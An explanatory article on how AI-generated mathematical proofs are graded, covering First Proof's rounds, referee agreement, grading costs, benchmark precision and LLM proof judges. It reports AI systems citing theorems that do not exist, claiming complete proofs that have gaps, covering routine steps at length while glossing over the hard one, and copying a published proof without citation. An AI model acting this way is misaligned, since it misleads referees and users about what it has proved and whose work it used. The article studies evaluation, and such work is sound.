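Four of the ten problems were yes/no questions, so the referees' grades can be compared with a simple answer check. On Problems 1 and 7, the check would have agreed with the referees about all eight solutions. On Problem 8, three systems gave the right answer, yes, but none of their proofs passed.

Problem 8 is to determine whether a certain way of turning an ordered structure upside down extends to a larger structure. The mathematicians who posed it predicted before the test that a system would probably find the right construction but have more trouble verifying that it works. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution was generally readable, but it covered easy material at length and dealt with the crucial step in one vague paragraph, which relied on insufficient standard arguments and irrelevant books. Abouzaid and colleagues report that many solutions likewise gave meticulous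 detail on routine steps and very little on the hardest ones.

Other solutions relied on published results that don't exist. In Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. In Problem 3, the same model cited as known a lemma so strong that even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of an open conjecture.

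The subtlest false citation was in Problem 5, which asks for a proof or disproof that a certain process driven by random noise has at most one equilibrium distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly concluded that it does, and claimed a complete proof. But the proof applied a known result to every starting state, when the result covers only *almost every* one, meaning that it can fail on a set of states with probability zero. Dealing with those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. All three referees rejected the solution, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion, so an answer checker would have given both solutions the same mark. But ProofCouncil's argument was correct, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. It differed from the authors' argument and proved a stronger intermediate result.

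Referees also recognized borrowed work. Problem 2 is a variant of a theorem that Richard Schwartz published in 2025 about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line and reused its terms and the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. UCLA's solution cited two older papers but not Schwartz's. One of its referees, evidently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, quotes the organizer Lauren Williams calling the lack of citations in the systems' answers "egregious".

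All three solutions passed because the mathematics was right and the rules did not let bad citations lower a solution's grade further. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately if a person had submitted it. Because each solution received a single verdict, that verdict could not reflect both the quality of the mathematics and the conduct of the author.

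### The third round: separate scores and negative marks

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a paper on peer review and proof checking, observes that editors implicitly ask referees five different questions about a manuscript, including whether it is correct and whether the exposition is adequate, and that journals have never needed to separate them. In the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, however, thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days and scored each anonymous solution separately for correctness, exposition and attribution.

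The scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 for correctness. An unsubmitted solution scored 0. The organizers introduced the negative marks to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs. Suppose that a proof has probability q of being right, and that reviewers give 1 to right proofs and −1 to wrong ones. Submitting it then earns

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

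on average. This is above 0 only if q is more than 1/2, so a system does better to withhold a proof that is probably wrong. In the second round, a wrong proof cost a system no more than a blank page.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct solutions for each system, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind them.

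| System | Base model | Correct solutions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several other models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None (single model) | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Only Siege used the option to withhold solutions. It submitted five, of which three were correct. If the only marks were 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, Siege would total 1 and MerLean, with four right and six wrong, would total −2. Siege would then be ahead, even though MerLean had one more correct solution. A user who has to check every proof might well prefer Siege.

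In the second round, ProofCouncil received passing grades on six problems and OpenAI's model on five. Part of the rise since the first round comes from newer base models, but the problems were different, and their known solutions could now be up to 12 pages long. Each of the ten problems had a correct solution from at least one system.

The separate scores show that writing and citation lagged behind correctness. According to First Proof (2026), reviewers found the citations adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. Under the second round's rules, most of these faults would have gone unrecorded because the solutions would have passed.

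First Proof's expert scores apply only to the solutions that the referees read. *Continual Graph Memory* reports nine full solutions from a later run of its own system, Ansatz, on the third-round problems. But its grader was a language model that compared the system's conclusions with the published answers and did not review the proofs, so Ansatz's nine is a different kind of score from ProofCouncil's nine.

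### How far experts agree

First Proof published its referees' recommendations, so readers can measure how often the referees disagreed. *Continual Graph Memory* transcribes all 100 recommendations from the second round. On 30 of the 39 solutions, every referee chose the same one of the four verdicts. Pairing the referees of each solution gives 83 pairs, of which 68 (82%) chose the same verdict and 81 agreed on whether the solution passed or failed, which decided the score.

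Three of the nine splits were on Problem 1, between flawless and minor revisions. In their text, Abouzaid and colleagues describe the referees as unanimous for minor revisions in two of these three, so the true number of splits may be seven. The table shows the other six of the nine splits.

| Solution | Referees' verdicts | Editors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 4, ProofCouncil | major, reject | reject |
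| Problem 7, ProofCouncil | flawless, flawless, minor | flawless |
| Problem 7, UCLA | minor, minor, major | minor |
| Problem 7, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | flawless, minor, minor | flawless |
| Problem 7, Momus | flawless, minor, minor | minor |
| Problem 8, ProofCouncil | major, major, reject | reject |

The referees' recommendations did not fully determine the editors' verdicts. The editors rejected ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 although two of its three referees had recommended major revisions. On Problem 7, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Momus got the same recommendations but different final verdicts. None of these decisions changed whether a solution passed, but they would affect scores on a scale that gave points for each verdict.

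UCLA's solution to Problem 7 was the only one that some referees passed and others failed. The referees agreed that its arguments were correct and that it was too badly written to publish. It was far too long, for instance, and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. They disagreed about how much the writing should count, and the third round's separate scores can remove this kind of disagreement.

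The 98% agreement on pass or fail probably overstates how well two experts working separately would agree on a typical proof. The referees worked in the same building and could consult one another on the mathematics. Many of the rejected solutions were also easy to judge, since some were explicitly partial and two were attempts to prove the opposite of the correct result. The 90.4% agreement between judges in the Open Proof Corpus may be a better guide to routine marking.

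Experts disagree more on harder cases. After First Proof's first round, Google asked experts to assess the solutions of Aletheia, its mathematics research system. Five of the seven who judged its proof for Problem 8 considered it correct. If each expert independently had a 5% chance of misjudging a proof, at least two of seven would be wrong only about 4% of the time. The split could be due to chance, but the experts more likely disagreed about how much a proof may leave out.

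The result then depends on how the marks are combined. Aletheia's solution counted as correct by majority vote. If the experts had used the third round's scale and given only 1 or −1, their marks would have averaged (5 − 2)/7, or about 0.43, below the 0.5 needed to count as correct.

Agreement also has a limit as evidence, because referees who all overlook the same gap agree perfectly.

### Why long machine-written proofs are hard to mark

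An IMO coordinator marks hundreds of attempts at one problem, most of them a few pages long, and soon learns the usual approaches and mistakes. A referee in the second round of First Proof had at most four solutions to a problem, each up to 12 pages long and possibly using a method nobody had tried. The referee had no marking scheme and no collection of similar solutions for comparison.

Weak points are also easier to spot in students' scripts. A student who is stuck usually writes less, crosses things out or stops, while a model's prose may not show where the argument is weak. The amount of detail may even mislead, since Abouzaid and colleagues found the most detail where the mathematics was easiest. A referee who gives each passage attention in proportion to its length will give too little to the step most likely to be wrong.

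Referees of research proofs have to check citations, which olympiad markers rarely need to do. A student may quote a few famous theorems that the marker already knows, but a research proof may depend on a dozen papers. The referee has to confirm that each paper exists and contains the cited result under exactly the conditions the proof needs. The error about "almost every" starting state in Problem 5 was a mismatch in those conditions.

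Even correct solutions were slow to read. All three referees of UCLA's solution to Problem 6 judged it correct, but one found its technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that checking it line by line was "quite difficult". No solution to Problem 2, a geometry problem, included a diagram. Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "a painful, thankless task".

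Accepting a proof takes more checking than rejecting it. A referee can stop at the first fatal error, as with Guth's nonexistent theorem, but has to follow every step of a proof before accepting it. So as models produce more correct proofs, referees need more time per solution on average. Journals usually give referees half a year or more, but even then, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, correctness is what they are least able to guarantee for long proofs.

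The hardest solutions to mark may be those that are nearly right. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relied on a statement presented as a known fact. The referees found that the statement wasn't in the literature, but they thought it was probably true and spent a long time looking for ways to prove it. They had to start doing the research themselves to decide how serious the gap was.

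## What expert grading costs and how it limits a benchmark's size

A referee who has to redo part of a proof to judge one gap may spend hours on a single solution, and a benchmark needs marks for many solutions. The total cost of a test is roughly

C = F + P × M × A × (r + G × h × w).

F is the fixed cost of writing and checking the problems and rubrics. P is the number of problems, M the number of models and A the number of attempts at each problem. Each attempt costs r to run, and G graders paid w per hour each spend h hours reading it.

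The grading cost, G × h × w, is close to zero with an answer checker. With experts it is often the largest expense, and it must be paid again for every new model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) therefore calls proof grading "a recurring cost."

Petrov and colleagues' test on the 2025 USAMO had only six problems, but with eleven models, four attempts per problem and two judges per solution, it required 528 readings. The same design with 400 problems, the size of IMO-AnswerBench, would require 35,200.

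### How long graders take

In First Proof's second round, 30 referees met for two days and marked 39 solutions. If they all spent both days marking and did none outside the meeting, they spent 60 referee-days, or about one and a half days per solution. They wrote 100 reports, so a report took up to 0.6 of a day on average, or nearly five hours.

The third round also had 30 reviewers for two days. They had 45 solutions to mark because Siege withheld five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*.

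*QEDBench* had 48 evaluators mark five models' proofs of 272 university-level problems, and reports more than 1,000 hours of work. That time covers scoring each proof, justifying the score in writing and marking the errors on a copy of the solution. Two experts read each proof whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements. If every proof had two readers, each reading took about 22 minutes on average. The experts also revised rubrics that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted, and the 1,000 hours may not include that work.

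Hourly pay is harder to estimate because many graders work for little or nothing. Volunteers mark the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), an online contest for students, and First Proof says only that its referees receive "modest research funding". The estimates in this section assume $50 an hour and an eight-hour day. Paying specialists $100 an hour would double the costs.

| Project | Solutions | Expert time | Time per solution | Cost per solution |
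|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEDBench | about 1,360 | over 1,000 hours | 44 minutes | $37 |
| First Proof, second round | 39 | up to 480 hours | 12.3 hours | $615 |
| First Proof, third round | 45 | up to 480 hours | 10.7 hours | $533 |

The QEDBench figures are minimums and the First Proof figures are close to maximums, so the true gap is probably smaller than the one in the table, though it is still large. QEDBench took its problems from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, where an expert knows roughly what a proof should look like. First Proof's referees read new arguments about unpublished results.

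Student contests spread the work on each problem over more solutions. In the 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad, 139 students entered and 49 people marked their scripts (Chen, 2025). With six problems, that makes at most 834 scripts, or about 17 per marker. Four "problem captains" wrote the marking schemes and signed off on every script for their problems. A captain could use each scheme for up to 139 scripts, and would get faster as the same mistakes came up again. QEDBench had only five solutions to each problem and First Proof four or five, so the work of writing a rubric or understanding a problem applied to very few solutions.

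One way around this is to use a jury that is already grading a contest. Dekoninck and colleagues arranged for the official juries of two 2025 university contests, the Putnam and the Miklós Schweitzer competition, to grade models' solutions. Grading a few extra scripts adds little to a jury's work, but such contests are held only once a year and the organizers have to agree.

### Marking can cost far more than solving

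In the second round of First Proof, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered all ten problems for $117, or about $12 each. Marking one answer cost about $615 in referee time at the assumed rate, about 50 times as much. In the third round, First Proof spent $36 on GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and marking cost nearly 150 times as much as solving.

This ratio depends on the system. The UCLA harness cost $4,799 in the second round, or $480 a problem, not far below the cost of marking. Abouzaid and colleagues report that all four systems together cost about $9,100, part of it estimated from the systems' logs, compared with $24,000 for referee time at $50 an hour.

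Referees also spend time on wrong solutions. All ten solutions from Humanize, the open-weight system in the third round, contained major errors. At the average rate, they took about 13 of the 60 referee-days, though referees can often reject a bad proof faster. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the round's negative marks made the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. At the same average rate, Siege saved the referees nearly seven days by withholding five solutions.

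The fixed cost F was also substantial. To get ten problems for the second round, the contributors prepared about 20. Each problem needed a refereed solution and a statement describing the solution's novelty, strategy and difficulty. The research behind the problems had taken from a few hours, for Problem 7, to four or five months of serious effort by two people, for Problem 6. The mathematicians would have done that research anyway, so the most time-consuming part of making the benchmark required no extra work.

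### The price of marking MATH by hand

MATH has 5,000 test problems, and marking one model's solutions by hand would cost about $21,000 on the following assumptions:

- The model makes one attempt at each problem.
- One person reads each solution, for five minutes on average.
- The grader earns $50 an hour.
- MATH's own worked solutions take the place of rubrics, so F is zero.
- Nobody needs training, and nobody checks the marks.

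The total grading time is 5,000 × 5 minutes, or about 417 hours. Five minutes is a guess for high school problems when the grader has a worked solution, and it affects the estimate more than any other assumption.

| Reading | Hours | Cost for one model |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, 5 minutes | 417 | $21,000 |
| Two graders, 5 minutes each | 833 | $42,000 |
| QEDBench's pace, 44 minutes per solution | 3,676 | $184,000 |

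The last row is too high for MATH, because QEDBench's problems are harder, but it is a reasonable estimate for 5,000 university-level proofs. Even at the lowest figure, grading 50 models would cost over $1 million. A program can mark all 250,000 solutions for almost nothing, and can mark them again if somebody corrects a reference answer.

### Where the money goes in an automatic benchmark

When marking is nearly free, most of the money goes into making problems and running models. Dekoninck and colleagues need about $100 of model calls and one day of human review to produce a monthly edition of ArXivMath. If the reviewer's day costs $400, an edition costs $500, or about $9 for each of the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition. The price is low because the source papers already contain the answers and their proofs.

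The team still skipped the July 2026 edition because it lacked the money to create and evaluate it. Running the models probably accounts for most of the cost. MathArena estimates that a problem costs an average of $1.07 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $11.49 with Gemini 4 Argon across its active tests, or about $61 and $655 for 57 questions. Running five models that the team compares in detail would cost nearly $1,200 in total, more than twice the price of writing the questions. MathArena therefore doesn't run every model on every test. It fills the gaps with *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the available answers, then predicts the missing scores.

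A harder automatic test can cost much more to run. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests models on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so no referee has to read the proof. But the budget is $300 per problem, so testing one model can cost up to $20,400, and testing five can cost up to $102,000. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

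Final-answer problems written by experts may also need paid checking long after release. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs FrontierMath, announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in the original 2024 version. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), after a human review Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. If a specialist needed four hours per problem, reviewing all 350 at $50 an hour would cost $70,000. But the owner of an automatic test pays for each correction only once, and can then use the corrected problem to test every later model.

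### What a small test does to precision

Because each expert-marked solution is expensive, expert-marked tests are small, and small tests give imprecise scores. Suppose a model would solve a share p of all problems of a certain kind, and the test is a random sample of n of them. The score will typically miss p by about one *standard error*,

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and will fall within two standard errors about 95% of the time. The table uses p = 0.7.

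| Problems | A benchmark of this size | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | First Proof | 14.5 |
| 60 | IMO-ProofBench | 5.9 |
| 272 | QEDBench | 2.8 |
| 400 | IMO-AnswerBench | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | MATH | 0.65 |

IMO-ProofBench, which needs human markers, is less than a sixth the size of IMO-AnswerBench, which comes from the same team.

The two-standard-error rule is too crude for ten problems, but a more careful calculation gives a similar result. In First Proof's third round, GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil scored 7 and 9 out of 10. A score of 7 is compatible with a true success rate of about 40% to 89%, and a score of 9 with about 60% to 98%.

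Both systems faced the same problems, so only the problems on which their results differed help show which is better. In the case most favorable to ProofCouncil, it solved everything that Astra solved and two more. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to win each of those two problems, and one or the other would win both half the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better on research problems in general. It is good evidence about these ten problems, which may be what a mathematician wants to know. First Proof's organizers also chose their problems for balance across fields and for difficulty, not at random, and a standard error does not account for that.

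Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems, so grading costs rise quickly with precision. For a standard error of 2 points at p = 0.7, a test needs 0.21/0.02², or 525 problems. At QEDBench's rates, marking one model's solutions to them would take 386 hours and cost about $19,000. At the rates of First Proof's second round, it would take about 808 referee-days and cost $323,000.

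Testing each model several times on the same problems provides more data without adding to F, but how much this helps depends on the model's consistency. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, four attempts at each of ten problems are as good as 40 problems, and the standard error falls from 14.5 points to 7.2. If it always solves seven of the problems and never solves the other three, marking four attempts costs four times as much as marking one and adds no information. Petrov and colleagues' results were closer to the second case, since most models tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts.

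Combining successive rounds doesn't work well either. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling First Proof's second and third rounds into a single success rate, because both the problems and the scoring rules changed between rounds.

### What partial credit recovers

Partial credit gives more information per solution. The standard error of the average mark over n solutions is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the marks as a fraction of full marks. For a given average, s is largest when every solution gets either full marks or nothing, so any partial credit reduces it.

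The next table compares three invented patterns of marks on a ten-problem test. In each, the model earns 70% of the points on average.

| Share of solutions with each mark (out of 7) | Standard error in points | Right-or-wrong problems needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (70%), 0 (30%) | 14.5 | 10 |
| 7 (50%), 6 (20%), 1 (20%), 0 (10%) | 12.7 | 13 |
| 7 (55%), 3 (30%), 1 (15%) | 10.9 | 18 |

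In the third pattern, partial credit is worth as much as eight extra problems. But the second pattern is closer to olympiad practice, where markers avoid the middle of the scale. For example, the USEMO scheme for Problem 2 gives an incomplete solution at most 3 points and an essentially correct one at least 5, so no solution gets 4. Disagreement between markers about partial credit would reduce the gain further.

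An average mark also differs from a success rate. The three invented models have the same average mark, but they completely solve 70%, 50% and 55% of the problems. Someone who needs complete proofs would prefer the first model.

Partial credit also takes work to define. The USEMO scheme for Problem 1, which asks for all values of λ that satisfy a certain condition, gives 1 point for showing that λ = −1 works and 2 points for proving either that |λ| is at least 1 or that it is at most 1. It also lists several observations that earn nothing and specifies which partial marks can be added together. Complete solutions have a separate list of deductions, such as 2 points for missing a small case. A benchmark designer who wants reliable partial credit needs someone to write a document like this for every problem.

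### Written answers in school testing

Designers of school exams faced the same choice decades earlier, because machines could score multiple-choice answers while people had to read the written ones. They judge a test partly by its *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between students and not from chance. Adding more questions of the same kind raises reliability. If a test has reliability ρ, a test k times as long has reliability

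kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an hour of multiple choice has a reliability of 0.9 and an hour of written answers has 0.75. By the formula, the written test would have to last three hours to reach 0.9, and people would have to read three hours of writing from each student. The written test would take more of the students' time and cost more to grade, though it may look more like real work.

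*Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores* (Wainer and Thissen, 1993) treated the mix of question types as a problem of efficiency. ("Constructed response" is the testing profession's term for answers that students write themselves.) Different types of question need different scoring, but a school or university often wants one combined score. Wainer and Thissen described how to weight the parts. They also proposed two measures of effectiveness for designers who would rather choose an efficient mix in advance and add up the raw scores.

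A companion study, *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993), applied item response models, the family of methods that MathArena now uses, to the College Board's Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and US history. These exams test American high school students on university-level subjects. The written sections gave little information beyond what the multiple-choice sections provided.

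Later evidence from younger students is less one-sided. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) analyzed two international school surveys, including mathematics questions from TIMSS 2007 with about 161,000 students. Multiple choice was more precise for students near the average, and written answers were more precise for the weakest and the strongest. In mathematics, scores in the two formats correlated almost equally well with students' school grades. Since neither reliability nor validity depended much on the format, they concluded that test designers should consider costs when choosing a format.

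Only part of this argument applies to language models. Large tests that a program can mark still have the advantage in reliability, but a cheap format can replace an expensive one only if both rank test-takers in much the same way. Most students who can pick the right answer have learned to work it out, and the written answers in these exams were much shorter than an olympiad proof. Models with similar final-answer scores, however, can differ widely in how often their proofs are valid.

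In the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score and o3 almost 30% when they required a correct proof as well as a correct answer. If both models had started at 70%, they would have ended at about 64% and 49%. The final-answer test would then overestimate o3's rate of valid proofs by 21 points, however many problems it included. A hand-marked sample of just six problems would be about as accurate, with a standard error of about 20 points. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose final-answer score would be about 6 points too high, the sample would need about 73 problems. Telling the two models apart with reasonable confidence would take about 80 hand-marked problems per model, while a final-answer test of any size would show a tie.

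A small expert-marked test can measure proof-writing more accurately than a huge automatic one, especially when models' answers are much better than their arguments. As that gap shrinks, the expert-marked test needs more solutions to stay more accurate.

### Costs other than money

The number of available specialists limits a benchmark's size even when there is enough money to pay them. First Proof needed several rounds of invitations to find its 30 referees, and QEDBench assigned its 48 evaluators problems in fields where they had published. A test of 400 research problems with three referees each would need 1,200 reviews from experts who also have their own research to do.

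Grading also delays results. First Proof announced its second round on March 14, 2026, ran the systems at the end of May and published the results on June 10. Grading took only five days because the organizers had booked the referees in advance and brought them together. Chen's contest took place on October 25 and 26, 2025, and the results came out on December 30, although Chen attributes most of the wait after grading to his own slowness.

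Results can go out of date within a few months. QEDBench's experts marked proofs by GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were current when the work began, but OpenAI and Anthropic released newer versions before the paper appeared. By First Proof's third round, four months after the second, OpenAI's entry was GPT-6 Astra, and newer models have since followed. First Proof's next round is due in January 2027, while ArXivMath usually has a new edition every month.

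Funding for graders can create conflicts of interest. Abouzaid and colleagues asked the companies whose systems they were considering for unrestricted donations, and Anthropic and OpenAI both gave. The donations pay for creating problems and assessing solutions, including payments to referees, so the companies under test help pay the people who grade them. To limit the risk, the organizers don't tell referees which system wrote a solution, don't pay editors or directors from the donations, and publish the referees' reports. The project's first round had no funding, which avoided the problem, but it also had no formal grading.

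Conflict-of-interest rules, such as First Proof's ban on contributors working for AI companies, also shrink the pool of experts. As more mathematicians work for these companies, such rules will exclude more of the people best able to write or judge hard problems.

Finally, experts have to mark solutions again for every new model. First Proof also needs new problems each round, because it publishes the solutions with the results, so the cost F recurs. Luong and colleagues kept their 60 proof problems and rubrics fixed, so experts only have to repeat the marking. To reduce that cost, they built a language-model grader for other researchers to use on future models, although they relied on human experts for all their main results.

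## Language models as graders of proofs

ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues built to grade proofs, is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a long prompt. It is an LLM judge, like the models that compare short answers, but its task is much harder because it has to decide whether every step of an argument follows and how much credit an incomplete argument deserves.

### What a judge receives and returns

A judge can work from the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and a rubric. The reference solution and rubric matter most when the proof is incomplete. Suppose a response to the IMO problem about pairs (a, b) proves that ab + 1 divides a^n + b for suitable n and then stops. A judge can see from the official solution that this is the central idea, but would otherwise have to solve the problem first or guess how far the response has got.

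ProofAutoGrader gets all four texts. Its prompt sets out this procedure:

1. Read the reference solution and the rubric, and identify the key steps.
2. Check the logic of every step in the candidate proof, and list the errors and gaps.
3. Assess how much real progress the proof makes.
4. Compare these findings with the rubric, and give 7, 6, 1 or 0 points.

The prompt describes the reference solution as one valid approach and warns the judge about solutions that "pretend" to be correct. The judge writes out its reasoning and puts the mark between fixed tags, where a program can find it.

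The same judge can give the same proof different marks on different runs, so some graders combine the marks from several runs. If five runs give 7, 7, 6, 6 and 2, the median is 6, the average is 5.6 and the lowest is 2. One odd run has little effect on the median, but taking the median doesn't help if the model overlooks the same gap every time. Taking the lowest mark counters leniency, but a single harsh run then decides the result. Using different models can help because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

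### How much the reference solution and the rubric help

Ma and colleagues tested these choices one at a time. They took 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025 and had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write a proof for every problem. Five experts marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7, using rubrics that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted. On the 41% of proofs marked by more than one expert, the marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

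Six language models then marked the same proofs with different materials. The table shows the mean error, the average distance from the expert's mark in points out of 7, for five of them.

| Judge | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With rubric | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
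| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without a rubric or a reference solution, all six judges were too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average, and they overrated poor proofs the most. For proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 gave about 1.7 points more without the two texts than with them. The rubric alone removed most of this excess. Adding the reference solution to the rubric helped only o3 and made the other judges more generous again.

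The best design, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, gives o3 both texts and takes the median of five runs. Its mean error was 0.926 points, compared with 0.981 for a typical single run. Its mark was within one point of the expert's on 77.7% of the 435 proofs and off by two or more on the other 97 or so. Having the judge list errors before assigning a mark helped the weaker o4-mini but raised o3's error from 0.96 to 1.07.

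The experts and the judges used the same rubrics, which probably makes the judges look more accurate than they are. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated rubric for each problem, its marks agreed less with the experts'. Part of the judge's accuracy therefore comes from using the same point values for each step as the experts.

To handle proofs that don't follow the route a rubric expects, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, build the rubric from whichever known solution is closest to the candidate proof. Their method has five steps, each a separate call to a language model:

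1. Sort the known solutions to the problem into groups by approach.
2. Find the group that most resembles the candidate proof.
3. Break a solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide seven points among those steps.
5. Look for errors in the candidate proof and for contradictions with the known solution, then mark the proof against the rubric.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 don't depend on the candidate proof, so a benchmark can run them once and store the results. Only steps 2 and 5 have to be repeated for each new proof.

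Mahdavi and colleagues tested the method on two sets of proofs, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The first set contained 385 solutions to 2025 IMO and USAMO problems, which MathArena's human judges had marked. The team left out many zero-point solutions, which would otherwise have dominated the set. The second set contained 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems. The team marked these on a four-point scale and converted the marks to a seven-point scale.

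| Method | Mean error, MathArena solutions | Mean error, shortlist solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no reference solution | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest known solution, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Five steps | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Five steps, more points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Five steps, points for proving intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |

Here too, the rubric helped more than the reference solution alone. The simplest judge almost never gave fewer than 3 points, even to solutions that deserved 0. It could recognize a complete proof but couldn't measure progress in an incomplete one.

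Running the same method several times and averaging the marks did not consistently help, but averaging four different methods cut the error on the shortlist solutions to 1.11. Ma and colleagues similarly got only a small improvement from five runs of o3, since repeated runs of one judge tend to make the same mistakes.

Both studies used contest problems with published solutions, and Mahdavi and colleagues needed several solutions per problem to sort into groups. A new research problem usually has at most one known proof, so a judge would have less to compare with when a model takes a different approach.

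### Why a judge's averages look better than its marks

Luong and colleagues compared ProofAutoGrader with experts on 840 proofs that 14 models had written for IMO-ProofBench. The correlation between ProofAutoGrader's average mark for each model and the experts' average was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. It was 0.87 across 170 internal Google systems that the team had tested on the advanced problems while preparing for the 2025 IMO.

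The same team's IMO-GradingBench tests how well a model marks individual solutions. It contains 1,000 solutions to the advanced problems, each with an expert's mark, and the judge sorts each one into one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The categories are about equally common, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. The best judge, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model used in ProofAutoGrader, was right 44.3% of the time, and its marks were off by about 2.1 points on average.

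Part of this contrast arises because judges on IMO-GradingBench see only the problem and the solution. The rest comes from averaging, which lets marks that are too high offset marks that are too low. If a judge's marks have random errors with a standard deviation of two points, the average of 30 marks has a standard error of 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. A benchmark score can therefore be fairly accurate even if many of the marks behind it are wrong.

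Averaging scores doesn't remove a judge's leniency, and the correlation with expert scores doesn't reveal it. Suppose experts give three models 20%, 40% and 60% of the points, and a judge gives them 50%, 60% and 70%. The correlation is exactly 1, because each of the judge's scores is 40 points plus half the expert score. The judge ranks the models correctly, but it more than doubles the weakest model's score and halves the gaps between models.

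The simplest judge in Mahdavi and colleagues' test gave the MathArena solutions marks that had a correlation of 0.66 with the human marks and a mean error of 2.32 points. The judge could partly distinguish better proofs from worse ones, but its marks were so inflated that giving every solution the same average mark would have produced a smaller mean error, 1.87 points.

Luong and colleagues describe two of ProofAutoGrader's mistakes. In one, a proof shows that a quantity A is at least B and also at least C, then concludes that B is at least C. ProofAutoGrader missed this error, although the conclusion fails, for example, when A = 3, B = 1 and C = 2. In the other, a model found an unfamiliar solution whose main lemma left out a necessary condition. Adding the condition easily repaired the proof, and the expert gave it 6 points, but ProofAutoGrader marked the whole solution wrong because the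 lemma was false as written. Luong and colleagues recommend that people verify the marks whenever individual results matter.

### Judges of university-level proofs

Leniency was a bigger problem in *QEDBench*, where seven language models marked the same university-level proofs as the human experts. The models had rubrics that experts had revised. A proof passed if it earned at least 0.9 out of 1, and the human experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the models. For GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, the false rejection rates can be calculated from the other figures.

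| Judge | Proofs passed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but this is partly luck. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would pass about 128 wrong ones and fail about 83 right ones. These errors mostly cancel, so its pass rate is only 4.5 points too high even though about one in five of its marks is wrong.

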